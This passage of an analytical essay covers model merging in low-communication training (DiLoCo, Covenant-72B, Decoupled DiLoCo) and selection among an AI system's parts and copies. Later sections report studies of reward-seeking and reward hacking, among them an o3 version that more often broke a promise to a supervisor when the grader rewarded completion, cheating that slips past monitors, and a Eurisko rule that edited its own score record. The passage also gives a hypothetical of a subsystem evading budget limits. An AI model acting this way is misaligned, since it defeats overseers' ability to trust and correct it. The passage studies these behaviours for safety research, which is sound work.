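where λ is a scaling factor that the researchers tune. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, point out that DiLoCo in its simplest form does exactly this, over and over.

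A merged model often does better across all the tasks than any one specialist, but worse than each specialist at its own task. The usual explanation is interference, in which training on different tasks pushes the same weights in different directions. Interference gets worse as more models are merged and as they train separately for longer.

Suppose three copies change the same weight by +0.4, +0.3 and −0.2. The plain average is about +0.17. The TIES method first drops each copy's smallest changes. Then, for each weight, it checks whether the positive or negative changes have the larger total, and averages only the changes in that direction. If the first step keeps all three changes, the result is +0.35 and the third copy's change is discarded. Another method, DARE, drops a random share of each copy's changes and scales up the rest to compensate. Any such rule favours some kinds of change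 over others.

Horoi and colleagues tested these rules in DiLoCo with eight workers. Plain averaging, without momentum, gave a loss (a measure of prediction error) of 2.990. TIES gave 2.997 and DARE 2.993, and both did worse the more changes they dropped. A different approach, Iso-C, reduced the loss to 2.929. It splits the combined change to each table of weights into independent directions and gives them all the same strength. Further tests with momentum showed that most of the benefit came from weakening the few strongest directions. In the plain average, a few large changes seem to have outweighed many smaller ones.

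### Why drifted copies can't simply be averaged

All these methods assume that a point between two good models is also a good model. A model with a single weight *w* shows how this can fail. Suppose its loss is (*w*² − 1)², which is zero at both *w* = 1 and *w* = −1. If one copy ends at 1 and another at −1, their average is 0, which has a loss of 1. But copies at 0.9 and 1.1, which have losses of 0.036 and 0.044, average to 1, which has zero loss.

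The loss curve bends upwards wherever *w* is greater than about 0.58. If both copies stay in that region, the loss of their average cannot exceed the average of their losses, even if they explore and make different mistakes. Merging is riskier for copies that start near 0, because a small difference in their data could send them in opposite directions.

Two models have linear mode connectivity if the loss stays low all along the straight line between their weights. Copies at 0.9 and 1.1 have it, while copies at 1 and −1 do not. Models fine-tuned from the same trained model tend to have it, which is the usual justification for merging them.

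Models with different starting points usually can't be merged by averaging their weights, and one reason is permutation symmetry. Reordering the units in a layer of a neural network doesn't change what the network does, provided that their connections move with them. For example, a network with two units can calculate the absolute value of a number. One unit multiplies the input by 1, the other multiplies it by −1, and each replaces a negative result with zero. The network then adds the two outputs. A second network does the same with the units in the opposite order. Averaging the two networks gives both units a weight of zero, so the merged network outputs zero for every input. A layer of 200 units has about 10³⁷⁵ equivalent orders, and nothing makes two networks trained from different random starts settle on the same one.

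McMahan and colleagues trained two models to recognise handwritten digits, each on a separate set of 600 images, and then averaged their weights. The averaged model was much worse than either original when the two had started from different random weights, but better than either on the full training set when they had started from the same weights. In principle, engineers can reorder the units of one network to match the other's before averaging, but copies of one model start with their units already matched. The copies also don't have to be fully trained before they separate. DiLoCo worked almost as well from random weights as from a partly trained model, possibly because it merged the copies again before they drifted far apart.

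### Low-communication training in 2026

DiLoCo's first tests used models of at most 400 million parameters (weights). Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) then tested larger models in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, and found that infrequent merging did less harm as models grew. With eight copies that merged every 30 steps, the loss was 3.9% higher than with standard training for a model of 35 million parameters, but only 1.1% higher for one of 2.4 billion. With two copies, the 2.4-billion-parameter model did slightly better than under standard training.

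The largest model trained this way over the internet is probably Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how volunteers, who could join and leave freely, ran the groups of chips that trained it. Up to 20 groups took part in each merge. Each group trained for 20 minutes, processing about 12 million tokens, and then spent 70 seconds on the merge. It sent only the largest 1 in 64 changes, rounded to two bits each, which shrank its update from nearly 300 gigabytes to about 2. It saved what it left out and added most of it to its next update, so small changes could build up until they were large enough to send.

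The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 65.6%. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6% against Llama's 84.3%. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and was trained on different data, so the comparison shows only that the method produced a model that is competent for its size.

Covenant-72B still has to pause training for each merge. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) removes the pause. The system splits the model into 24 fragments and exchanges one at each step, so each fragment is exchanged once every 24 steps. Copies keep training while their fragments are in transit, and a central program merges whatever has arrived. The paper describes this as choosing availability over consistency, by analogy with the CAP theorem. The copies never all hold identical weights, but training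 doesn't have to stop when one of them fails.

Google simulated the failures expected with 1.2 million chips. Training eight decoupled copies kept the chips doing useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for standard training. A 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks with decoupled training and 69.7 with standard training, and decoupled training used about a hundredth of the bandwidth. The results also held for a 9-billion-parameter model in tests without failures.

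Merging too few copies at a time did cause harm. In a test on a mix of faster and slower chips, the average score on vision tasks was 37.6 when the program waited for all eight copies, but only 25.7 when it merged whichever copy reported first. Adding a short grace period for more copies to report raised the score to 37.0 without delaying any of them. After a long failure, a copy rejoins by adopting another copy's current state, which presumably discards anything it had recently learned but not yet sent.

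Other designs don't require copies to agree exactly, even when they merge. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets copies mix their weights only approximately, as long as disagreement stays low, and reports results comparable to, or nearly the same as, DiLoCo's. *SPICE* (2026) found that when bandwidth is tightly limited, sending fewer weights to more copies works better than sending more weights to fewer copies.

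In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computation as the largest models overall, though the scale of such projects had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020. Covenant-72B, which used roughly 5 × 10²³ operations in training, is near the top of the range Epoch AI gave for internet-trained models.

One result suggests that merging can do damage that shows up only later. In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) trained eight copies of a small chatbot, merging them every 100 steps. The first stage of training went smoothly, though the loss was somewhat higher than in standard training. After fine-tuning for conversation, the merged chatbot scored 0.016 on a combined chat benchmark, while one trained the standard way scored 0.119. Returning to standard training for the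 later stages did not help. The researchers concluded that the copies' internal representations had drifted apart irreversibly.

That conclusion seems too strong. The loss in the first stage was 0.15–0.20 higher than with standard training, while Charles and colleagues found a gap of only 0.045 for a model of the same size that merged every 30 steps. The longer interval or poorly tuned settings might explain much of the difference. Covenant-72B also responded normally to fine-tuning, and the Decoupled DiLoCo Team found no harm to later training. The result is still a reason to test a merged model on more than the task its copies were trained on.

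### How often to merge

A system that merges less often saves bandwidth and lets its copies specialise, but it also gives them more time to diverge. In a simple model, each merge costs *c*, and divergence does harm at a rate *ut* once *t* minutes have passed since the last merge. If the system merges every *m* minutes, its average cost per minute is

*c*/*m* + *um*/2,

which is lowest at *m* = √(2*c*/*u*). If merges become four times as expensive, the best interval doubles. If copies diverge four times as fast, it halves.

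Douillard and colleagues tested intervals of 50 to 2,000 steps between merges. Increasing the interval from 50 to 1,000 steps raised perplexity by only 2.9% and cut communication by a factor of 20. Horoi and colleagues similarly found that, with eight copies, increasing the interval from 30 to 240 steps raised DiLoCo's loss by 2%. Sudden failures don't occur in the simple model, but the example with copies at 1 and −1 suggests that they might in real systems. When McMahan and colleagues let copies of a small language model train for very long between merges, learning stalled or the model got worse. This didn't happen with their digit recogniser, so a designer can't safely reuse one task's interval for another.

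The number of copies can matter more than the interval. Horoi and colleagues found that going from 8 copies to 128 raised DiLoCo's loss by 14%, and the best of their improved methods was still about 10% worse than standard training at 128 copies. Douillard and colleagues saw no such decline in performance between 8 and 64 copies. The results differ because Horoi's team kept the total data fixed, so each of the 128 copies processed only about 4,000 tokens per step, while each copy Douillard's team added brought more data and computation.

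Deployed copies are more like those in Douillard's experiment, since each has its own experience. But adding more copies soon brought little benefit there too. Going from 8 copies to 64 took eight times as much computation and improved perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. Epoch AI estimates that, for a fixed amount of computation, using eight copies instead of one wastes about a third of it. If that trend continued, 10,000 copies would need six times as much computation as a single centralised run to do equally well. A million copies would need about 15 times as much, but this is a very long extrapolation from experiments with eight.

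A designer could merge different parts of the model at different intervals. Decoupled DiLoCo already exchanges fragments of the model separately, though all on the same schedule. Copies might merge general knowledge every hour but go months without merging local skills, if the two turned out to depend on different weights.

### Learning without combining weights

Most deployed language models keep their weights fixed, so a copy keeps what it learns from its work in its records and notes. Patel's specialised copies might also be smaller than the central model, in which case their weights could not be averaged with the central model's.

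Distillation avoids this problem by training one model to imitate another's answers. Suppose a specialist gives each possible next word a probability *p*, and the central model gives it a probability *q*. Training adjusts the central model to reduce

Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*),

which is zero only when the two agree on every word. The models can have different sizes and their units can be in any order, so distillation still works for copies that have drifted too far apart to average. But it transfers only what the chosen inputs bring out. If a specialist in power stations never gets a question about a rare valve failure, the central model won't learn what the specialist knows about it. The work also grows with the number of specialists, and a model can forget old skills as it learns new ones. When Lidin and colleagues fine-tuned Covenant-72B, they mixed in 20% ordinary web text at one stage to limit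 such forgetting.

Copies can also send back records of what they did for a central system to learn from. Epoch AI describes one example, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, which trained a reasoning model this way with more than 800 groups of chips. Most of the groups attempted problems and sent in the records. The central system scored the attempts against each other and adjusted the model to make the better ones more likely. Copies in such systems often run a version that is two to five updates old, so they don't have to wait for the newest weights. If all the attempts at a problem score the same, the system discards them because it can't learn from them. A copy on Mars could also work this way, but the central model would learn only from what someone had thought to score.

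What agents learn can also go into ordinary software. Thomas, Müller and Karten (2026), in *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust*, describe how more than 2,000 instances of Prime Intellect's coding agent rewrote the agent's own program in two weeks. The recorded sessions show only about eight messages per instance. The company also used records of real sessions to find bugs and make the program faster. Every later instance benefits from this work because it runs the improved code, although its language model is the same.

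Written notes are the simplest kind of shared memory. They need little bandwidth, people can read them, and copies can add to them without coordination, though withdrawing an outdated note is harder than adding a new one. Patel suggests that a narrow channel may even help, because a copy has to work out what matters to put its knowledge into a few words. But reading a note on how to land an aircraft doesn't give a copy the skill to do it, and each copy has to find the note and use it correctly.

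### Skills, goals and histories

In the experiments with DiLoCo and its successors, all the copies train towards one objective, usually predicting the next word, and researchers judge the merged model by its loss and its scores on tests of knowledge and skill. There is good evidence that merging can combine facts and skills in this way, at least with moderate numbers of copies that have not drifted far apart. These experiments don't show what happens to goals, commitments or personal histories.

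Patel largely avoids the problem of goals by assuming that the copies' aims wouldn't conflict with the firm's. If their goals did diverge, averaging would be an odd way to settle the difference. Suppose one copy has learned from experience to put safety far above cost, while another has learned to favour cost. The merged model might strike a compromise, adopt one copy's priority or behave erratically, and the averaging formula doesn't ensure that the result would be acceptable to either copy. Federated averaging would also give more influence to the copy with more data, which makes sense for recognising digits, but handling more customers doesn't give a copy better goals.

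Checking whether a merge has gone wrong is also harder. Covenant-72B's organisers didn't trust all the volunteers, so in each round they tested a sample of the updates by measuring whether the model predicted text better with them. This test can catch an update that makes the model's predictions worse, but it might miss one that changes the model's aims without affecting its predictions. To test a merge of goals, researchers could train copies towards slightly different aims, merge them and give the merged model choices in which those aims conflict. They would also need to test it in unfamiliar situations, since it could behave well in every case they had thought of and badly in others.

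Merging can't reconcile incompatible commitments either. If the copies on Earth and Mars have each promised the last reserve to a different supplier, a merged model can remember both promises but keep only one.

Each copy's history is easier to keep in logs than in weights. Logs can record that one copy spent Tuesday repairing a pump on Mars while another was negotiating on Earth, and a merged model with both logs could still tell the two accounts apart. Averaging the copies' weights might preserve some of what each copy learned that day, but there is no reason to expect it to preserve which copy did what.

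The safest arrangement might be to merge the copies' skills but keep their goal fixed in a part of the system that no copy can change. Written instructions could be stored this way. But no one has found a set of weights in today's models that contains only their goals, so merging the copies' weights to share a skill also merges any changes in their goals.

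## Subagents and selection inside a single process

A single process has only one set of weights, so its designers never have to average goals that drifted apart in separate copies. It has no copies for selection to act on, but selection can act on anything that varies, carries over and spreads unequally. Inside one mind, that might include habits, notes and plans.

### Minds made of parts

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky argued in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that a mind consists of many small processes, which he called agents, each too simple to think. When a child plays with blocks, an agent called Builder makes a tower by calling on other agents to find, grasp and place each block, while one called Wrecker works to knock it down. Minsky proposed that an agent weakens relative to its rivals when its own subordinates stay in conflict. If Builder and Wrecker remain deadlocked, the agent in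 charge of play weakens, and the one in charge of eating may take over.

The child is still a single process, but its parts have different aims, like the two chess programs that could read each other's memory.

*Embedded Agency*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant (2019), treats such conflicts as a problem of "subsystem alignment", or designing an agent whose subsystems don't work against one another or against the whole. For example, if one part of a system learns only from the accuracy of its forecasts, and those forecasts influence what the system does, training will favour versions of the part that steer the system towards predictable situations, whether or not those situations are good. Demski and Garrabrant also warn that designers may accidentally create a troublesome optimiser, because a search through enough possible programs can turn up a program that runs its own search.

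Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2019) examined that possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Training is a search that adjusts a network's weights until the network scores well on some objective. If the trained network also searches for options that best meet an objective it represents internally, it is a learned optimiser, or "mesa-optimiser". The two objectives can differ because training only checks the network's behaviour on the training examples. Hubinger's team stressed that a learned optimiser is the whole network, not a small agent inside it. Their main worry is therefore that a single process may end up with one wrong goal, which is a different problem from having several goals.

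Richard Ngo's view is closer to Minsky's. In *Towards a scale-free theory of intelligent agency* (2025), he looks for one theory that would describe agents of every size, and models a large agent as a coalition of smaller ones that have found a way to decide together. If he is right, a mind with one stable goal is a coalition whose members have settled their differences, at least for now. The theory is still informal and doesn't include a method for finding the members in a real network.

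### What would count as a subagent

A subagent must pursue its own aim consistently enough that treating it as an agent helps predict what it does. A spelling checker fails this test because it just stops working if someone removes its dictionary.

A part that gathers data for a larger system might respond to a budget cut by labeling its requests as urgent and, when that stops working, by splitting them into requests too small to need approval. An observer could predict such moves by assuming that the part aims to keep gathering data, while a description of its normal function would be little help. The part would be a good candidate for a subagent if it also found ways around shortages of memory or network access. A single trick would be weak evidence, since a fixed rule could produce it.

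The experts in a mixture-of-experts model are specialised parts in this sense. Each expert processes the tokens it receives, but nothing suggests that it adjusts its output to attract more. Experts can still undergo selection. Shazeer and colleagues reported in 2017 that the part of the model that distributes tokens tends to send them to the same few experts, which then get more training, improve and receive even more tokens. Developers counter this with rules that spread the load. So a single process can have internal selection without subagents, and a designer could also build a subagent into a system where nothing undergoes selection.

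Researchers who study selection during training often use a looser unit, the "cognitive pattern". *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) takes the term from an earlier essay, which defines it as a computation inside an AI that influences the AI's actions. One example is a habit of picking up any rubbish that appears in the centre of the AI's camera view. A pattern's influence is how differently the AI would have acted without it. The rubbish habit can gain or lose influence even though it has no aim beyond picking up the next piece of rubbish.

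### Where something carries over

Many internal signals compete during a single pass through a network with fixed weights. In a language model's attention mechanism, for example, giving more attention to one word leaves less for the others. But this competition doesn't change the weights, so the next unrelated request starts from the same network. Selection requires inheritance, so there is no selection here, however large the network is and however much its parts conflict.

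Things change once the system uses its own output again.

| Process | What varies | What carries over | What spreads unequally |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass through fixed weights | Internal signals | Nothing | Nothing |
| Writing a long text | Phrases and lines of reasoning | The text so far | Phrases that the model tends to repeat |
| Written memory | Notes | Notes copied into the next version | Notes that survive each rewrite |
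| Sharing out computing time | Plans and rules | Revised plans and rules | Those with high scores |
| Training | Strategies | Changed weights | Strategies that earn reward |

A language model writes text in many passes, each of which reads what the earlier ones wrote. Holtzman and colleagues showed in 2019 that each time a model repeats a phrase, it can become more likely to repeat it again, until it writes little else. A useless phrase can spread this way, but only until the text ends.

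Selection can act on an AI system's written memory. Suppose a system rewrites its file of notes every day to save space. An ordinary note has a 90% chance of surviving each rewrite, but a note that begins "Important: always keep this" has a 99% chance. After 50 days, about 0.5% of the ordinary notes remain, compared with 61% of the notes with that phrase. The file now consists largely of notes whose wording helped them survive. If the system writes new notes in the style of old ones, the phrase will spread to them too. A fixed expiry date would limit this, but it would also delete some notes worth keeping.

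A well-known case of competition for computing time arose in the early 1980s in Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that invented and revised its own rules of thumb. Eurisko gave each rule a score for its worth and used the scores to decide what to work on. One new rule quickly reached almost the highest possible score. Lenat found that when other rules made a valuable discovery, this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. Eurisko was a single program with one memory, and the rule was far too simple to count as a subagent. The rule scored highly because rules could edit the record that determined their scores.

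Programs that search for good moves in games share out computing time more carefully. A common method gives the next trial to the plan with the highest value of

average result + √(ln *N* / *n*),

where *N* is the number of trials so far and *n* is the number that this plan has had. Suppose one plan averages 0.6 over 100 trials and another averages 0.5 over 4. Their values are about 0.82 and 1.58, so the neglected plan goes next. This stops an early favourite from winning just because it got more attention.

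The bonus works because the program can try a plan and measure the result. A superintelligence comparing plans for the next century would have to rely more on arguments, and a plan that had received more computing time would usually have better arguments behind it. In a planet-sized process, a fast region could also refine its favourite plan long before the other regions could criticise it.

### How training multiplies a small advantage

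Selection inside a single process is clearest in training, because training changes the weights that every later pass uses. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

If a model uses a strategy with probability *p*, the strategy's odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of those odds. If each update adds the strategy's reward advantage to its log-odds, an advantage of 0.01 adds 10 over 1,000 updates, which multiplies the odds by *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000. A strategy that the model initially used once in 10,000 attempts would then appear in about 69% of attempts. One that started at one in a million would be at only 2%, but it would reach even odds after about 1,380 updates.

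This assumes that a rare strategy gets the same push as a common one, which is often untrue. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give the update rule for a simplified model trained with GRPO, a widely used form of RL. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and an answer gains if it earns more than the group's average. Leave out GRPO's adjustment for how much the rewards vary, and consider just two strategies whose rewards differ by Δ. On average, their log-odds then shift by roughly

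2η*p*(1 − *p*)Δ

per update, where η sets the size of the steps. At *p* = 0.001, this is about 250 times smaller than at *p* = 0.5, because the model seldom tries the strategy and so seldom gets any reward for it. A rare strategy may therefore need luck, or help from similar situations in which it is already common.

RL can't strengthen a strategy that the model never tries. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* applies this to motivations, arguing that the reward can select only among those that the model explores. Researchers disagree about how much new variation RL creates. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that RL changed models' internal features only slightly and gradually, mostly in late layers that deal with formatting. Adjusting those features directly recovered about 80% of the improvement, which suggests that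 RL mainly brought out abilities the models already had. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) studied an artificial grammar whose training data they knew exactly, and argue that RL can also combine simple skills into new strategies. Developers could look for dangerous patterns before RL starts if it mostly brings out existing ones, but they would have to keep looking throughout if it also builds new ones.

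### Traits that nobody rewarded

A trait can spread in training even if the reward doesn't depend on it, as long as it tends to occur in answers that earn reward. Suppose a model gives four answers equally often. Both correct answers contain flattery, and so does one of the two wrong ones. An update multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1.2 and of each wrong answer by 0.8. The share of answers with flattery rises from 75% to 80%, although the grader checked only for correctness.

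Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking". They show that it follows the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to track a trait's average across generations:

Δ*T* = Cov(ω, *s*) + E(ω Δ*s*).

Here *T* is the average level of the trait, *s* is how strongly one answer shows it, and ω is the factor by which the update changes that answer's probability. The covariance is positive when answers with more of the trait gain probability. The last term accounts for changes in the same answer's trait score, which can happen if the trait is a feature inside the network. This term is zero for flattery in a fixed text.

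In one of the paper's experiments, a small language model learned to answer multiple-choice arithmetic questions from prompts that included a user's hint. The reward depended only on the correct answer. After 100 updates, models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in the test. Models trained without hints, or with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, showed almost no tendency to do this. With four options, as in the paper's sample question, following a hint that is right 25% of the time earns no more reward than guessing. The final changes in the trait were within 0.033 of the values given by the Price equation.

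The same method worked for features inside a network. The researchers followed 15 features of a 2-billion-parameter model through 20 updates on arithmetic word problems. Features initially associated with high reward generally became more active, and those associated with low reward became less active. Most of this change happened within five updates, while accuracy kept improving. To keep their measurements comparable, they trained only the layers after the one they were measuring, which developers would rarely want to do.

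The equation accounts for a change only after we know how an update altered the probabilities, so it doesn't forecast a whole training run. But it does show that a single process meets all the conditions for selection during training. However, the traits in these experiments were habits and features, not agents.

### Learning to please the grader

Reward-seeking comes closer to an aim. A reward-seeking model acts on what it thinks its grader will reward, even if the users or developers want something else. This is hard to detect, since a good grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed models' beliefs so that the grader's preferences conflicted with the developers'. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, with a different set for each copy. In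 one set, the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. The more the two copies differed in behavior, the more sensitive the model was to the grader.

The team tested the method on three models it had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. The team then applied it to versions of OpenAI's model o3 saved during an RL run without safety training. In one test, the model could complete a task only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

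| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Sensitivity to the grader also grew on average across 14 coding tests, though unevenly. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and EU law, the results changed little over the run. In a separate experiment, training an open model to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

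*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. The results may differ because of how much RL each model had, what tasks it trained on, or how capable it was to begin with.

Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation. For example, a model might try to please users in ordinary conversation but think about graders when it writes code. Different aims would then control the same weights at different times. From outside, this would look roughly like a coalition of subagents, but so could a single goal that calls for different behaviour in different settings. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misalignment of current systems as still somewhat incoherent, though increasingly centred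 on doing well in training and evaluations. That consistency is relevant to whether the misaligned behaviour meets the definition of a subagent.

### Why varied training may favour general aims

*Physics of RL*, an essay with a toy mathematical model, gives a reason to expect reward-seeking to spread when training covers many kinds of task. A model can learn a separate trick for each task or a general habit of working out what the grader will reward. In a single environment, the general habit can displace the separate tricks if it earns more reward from the start or improves faster with practice. With many environments, practice in each one also strengthens the general habit for use in the others.

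Suppose training on one environment adds 0.01 to the log-odds of reward-seeking there and 0.001 in every other environment. With one environment, the log-odds rise by 0.01 per round. With 101 similar environments, the log-odds in each rise by 0.01 from its own training plus 100 × 0.001 from the others, or 0.11 in total. A trick that works in only one environment gains nothing from training on the others. In the essay's simulations, enough variety could make reward-seeking dominant even if it started very rare, as long as it gave some advantage on average and transferred at least as well as the tricks did.

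The model assumes that contributions from different environments simply add up, that learning a local trick never makes reward-seeking more effective, and that every attempt falls into one of two categories. One reader objected that it ignores how hard a skill is to learn, and another that arithmetic also transfers widely but isn't reward-seeking. So varied environments may favour general skills of every kind, including the ones developers want.

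Hubinger's team had similarly argued in 2019 that training on varied tasks favours a network that can search for solutions itself, because learning a separate rule for every task would take more work. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a quantitative framework for such arguments, Trait Selection Decomposition. It describes which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and the team tested it on several RL pipelines. If varied training does favour general aims, the pressure would be hard to avoid in a superintelligence, which would presumably need very varied training. A single process would be fully exposed to it, because everything it learns goes into the same weights.

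### Voices in a chain of thought

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and it often reads like an argument between several people. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared such reasoning models with conventional ones on 8,262 problems. Another language model labelled the behaviours in each chain, and the comparison allowed for differences in length. The table shows how many percentage points more common each behaviour was in the reasoning model.

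| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B against Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking and answering its own questions | 34.5 | 45.9 |
| Shifting perspective | 21.3 | 37.8 |
| Reconciling conflicting views | 19.1 | 34.4 |

The researchers also trained small models with RL, rewarding only correct answers in the right format. Even so, the models came to use question-and-answer exchanges and changes of perspective more often. Models first trained on dialogues improved faster than models first trained on monologues.

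These voices don't seem to be subagents. The same weights produce all of them, and they disappear once the answer is finished, so a voice that wins one argument has no advantage in the next. Training strengthened the habit of debating, and the weights carry that habit from one answer to the next. This might change if a system kept its arguments in memory. For example, it could save notes from a voice that had been right about budgets and consult them next time, and that voice's point of view would start to persist.

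Networks that produce no written reasoning also show evidence of planning. Bush and colleagues (2025) found that a network trained through RL to play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, internally represented where it was going to push the boxes. When they altered these representations, the network followed the altered plan. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, report that simulated foragers learned to remember several food patches and to plan ahead, though nobody had built planning into them. These results support the idea of learned optimisers, but they don't show several optimisers competing inside one network. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, used more than 100 training sequences to examine the finding that trained agents often pursue unintended goals in new environments, but that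 finding doesn't show such competition either.

A process that grades itself may be especially prone to drift. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a 2-billion-parameter model score its own answers from 0 to 9 and used the scores as its reward. All 60 runs started from the same model and saw the same prompts in the same order, but each ended up somewhat different. Some models claimed to have feelings, one behaved like a party loyalist and another produced hyphenated nonsense. One learned to announce that its answer deserved full marks. Zhong calls this a toy project, and a much more capable system might judge itself better. But a singleton has no outside authority to correct it, so it would ultimately have to supply its own reward.

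### Conflict within genomes

A genome is a useful comparison because its genes are tightly coupled too. They share one body, and most can spread only if that body reproduces. Each copy of a gene normally has an even chance of reaching each offspring, so a gene usually does best when it helps the whole organism.

Selfish genetic elements spread by getting around this. The *t* haplotype, a stretch of chromosome in house mice, damages sperm that don't carry it. A male with one copy passes it on to more than 90% of his offspring, although many versions kill embryos that inherit two copies. If males pass such an element to 95% of their offspring and females to 50%, it increases by a factor of 1.45 each generation while it is rare. It would spread even if its carriers had 30% fewer offspring.

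In 1971, the biologist Egbert Leigh gave a reason why genes keep working together despite this pressure. When one gene spreads by harming the organism, the other genes lose out, so selection favours any change elsewhere in the genome that suppresses the harmful gene. Leigh compared the genome to a parliament whose members unite against one that hurts the others. Scott and West (2019) tested the argument with mathematical models in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*. In the models, the more harm a selfish element did, the more likely a suppressor was to evolve and the faster the suppressor spread. Selection also tended to favour selfish elements with larger effects, which made them more likely to be suppressed. The majority of genes generally prevailed over small groups with different interests.

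The parliament of genes argument applies less strongly to elements that do little harm, and the human genome evidently carries many of them. About 45% of it comes from sequences that copied themselves from place to place, though very few can still move.

Training a neural network acts like this majority interest by weakening patterns that lower the network's score. It usually relies on backpropagation, which calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the score and so shows which weights to adjust. The next update begins to weaken the pattern, whereas a genome can't respond until a suitable mutation occurs. But a pattern that doesn't lower the score during training is under no pressure to disappear, and one that raises it will spread even if it harms the system's real goal. Training therefore reinforces reward-seeking when it would have to suppress it, unlike the rest of a genome,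 which suppresses an element that harms it.

Sex reshuffles genes in each generation, which tends to separate a selfish gene from others that help it. The *t* haplotype is an exception because its inverted segments largely prevent the reshuffling. Most networks lack this protection, because weights that work together normally stay together from one update to the next. Dropout, a training method that switches off random units at each step, makes it harder for units to depend on particular other units. Srivastava and colleagues, who described it in 2014, cited the role of sex in evolution as a motivation.

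### One correction, few boundaries

Shared weights are an advantage when somebody knows what is wrong, because one update can change how the system behaves everywhere and no part can keep an old version of itself. The whole system also shares the credit for a good result, so a part that helps another succeed can gain from it, which is not always true of separate AI agents.

The same sharing makes a fault hard to find and contain, because a neural network has few obvious internal boundaries. Researchers look for circuits, which are groups of units that together carry out some computation. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) started from the idea that training selects circuits, but came to think that this skips the hard part of saying where one circuit ends and another begins. The idea's predictions depend on where those boundaries are drawn. One possible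 way to draw them is to look for parts that training strengthens and weakens together.

Penalties don't solve the problem of containment either. Developers can lower the reward when a monitor detects cheating during training, but this can favour forms of cheating that the monitor misses. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that confines what the model learns from flagged attempts to a separate set of weights within the network, which is removed after training. In the experiments, this prevented cheating, including some that the monitor couldn't detect, and the models still learned the intended task. The experiments used only small models with simple monitors, and the method depends on the monitor catching enough cheating for the model to learn the rest in the same weights.

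Designers could add stronger boundaries by dividing a system into modules that have their own weights and are connected by narrow links that people can read. Each module would be easier to inspect and replace, but the narrow links would also reduce coupling between modules. A module with its own memory and the authority to act on it would be close to being a separate instance.

Without such boundaries, the simplest remedy is to reset the entire system to a version saved before the fault, and someone must decide how far back to go. In the o3 run, the early version already broke its promise more often when it believed the grader rewarded completion, so returning to it would have reduced the problem but not removed it.

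## Selection among semi-autonomous copies

Selection inside a single process works mainly through training. In a many-copies system, selection also happens whenever the system chooses which instances to run and how many copies to make of each, which it must do constantly. Each instance carries what it has acquired since it started, so these choices can spread some of those traits and eliminate others without retraining the model. The strength of the effect depends on who decides what to copy, how long instances run, how often the system synchronises them, and what it keeps when it does.

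### Where inherited differences come from

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, concludes that a language model that only makes exact copies of its weights can replicate but cannot evolve. Hintze therefore also studied tiny models that write a program that builds and trains their successor. The program's text acts as the genome, and writing errors act as mutations. In one line of descent, 43 of 60 offspring were exact copies, and every error in the other 17 broke the program. When Hintze added a long passage of comments, which the computer ignores, a garbled word in one comment passed to all 20 of the mutant's offspring.

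Selection improved these replicators and lowered their mutation rates. Hintze notes that a language model, unlike any organism, can lower its own rate to zero. A many-copies system could start with a rate of zero by running only exact copies of one checked file, but it would then learn nothing from its instances' work. The danger comes from the changes it would keep in order to learn, such as updated weights, notes and revised instructions.

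Inherited changes could spread quickly. Bostrom pointed out that software copies need no time to grow up, so their numbers could double in days or less. If a round of copying takes an hour, 100 rounds take about four days, while 100 human generations take about 2,500 years.

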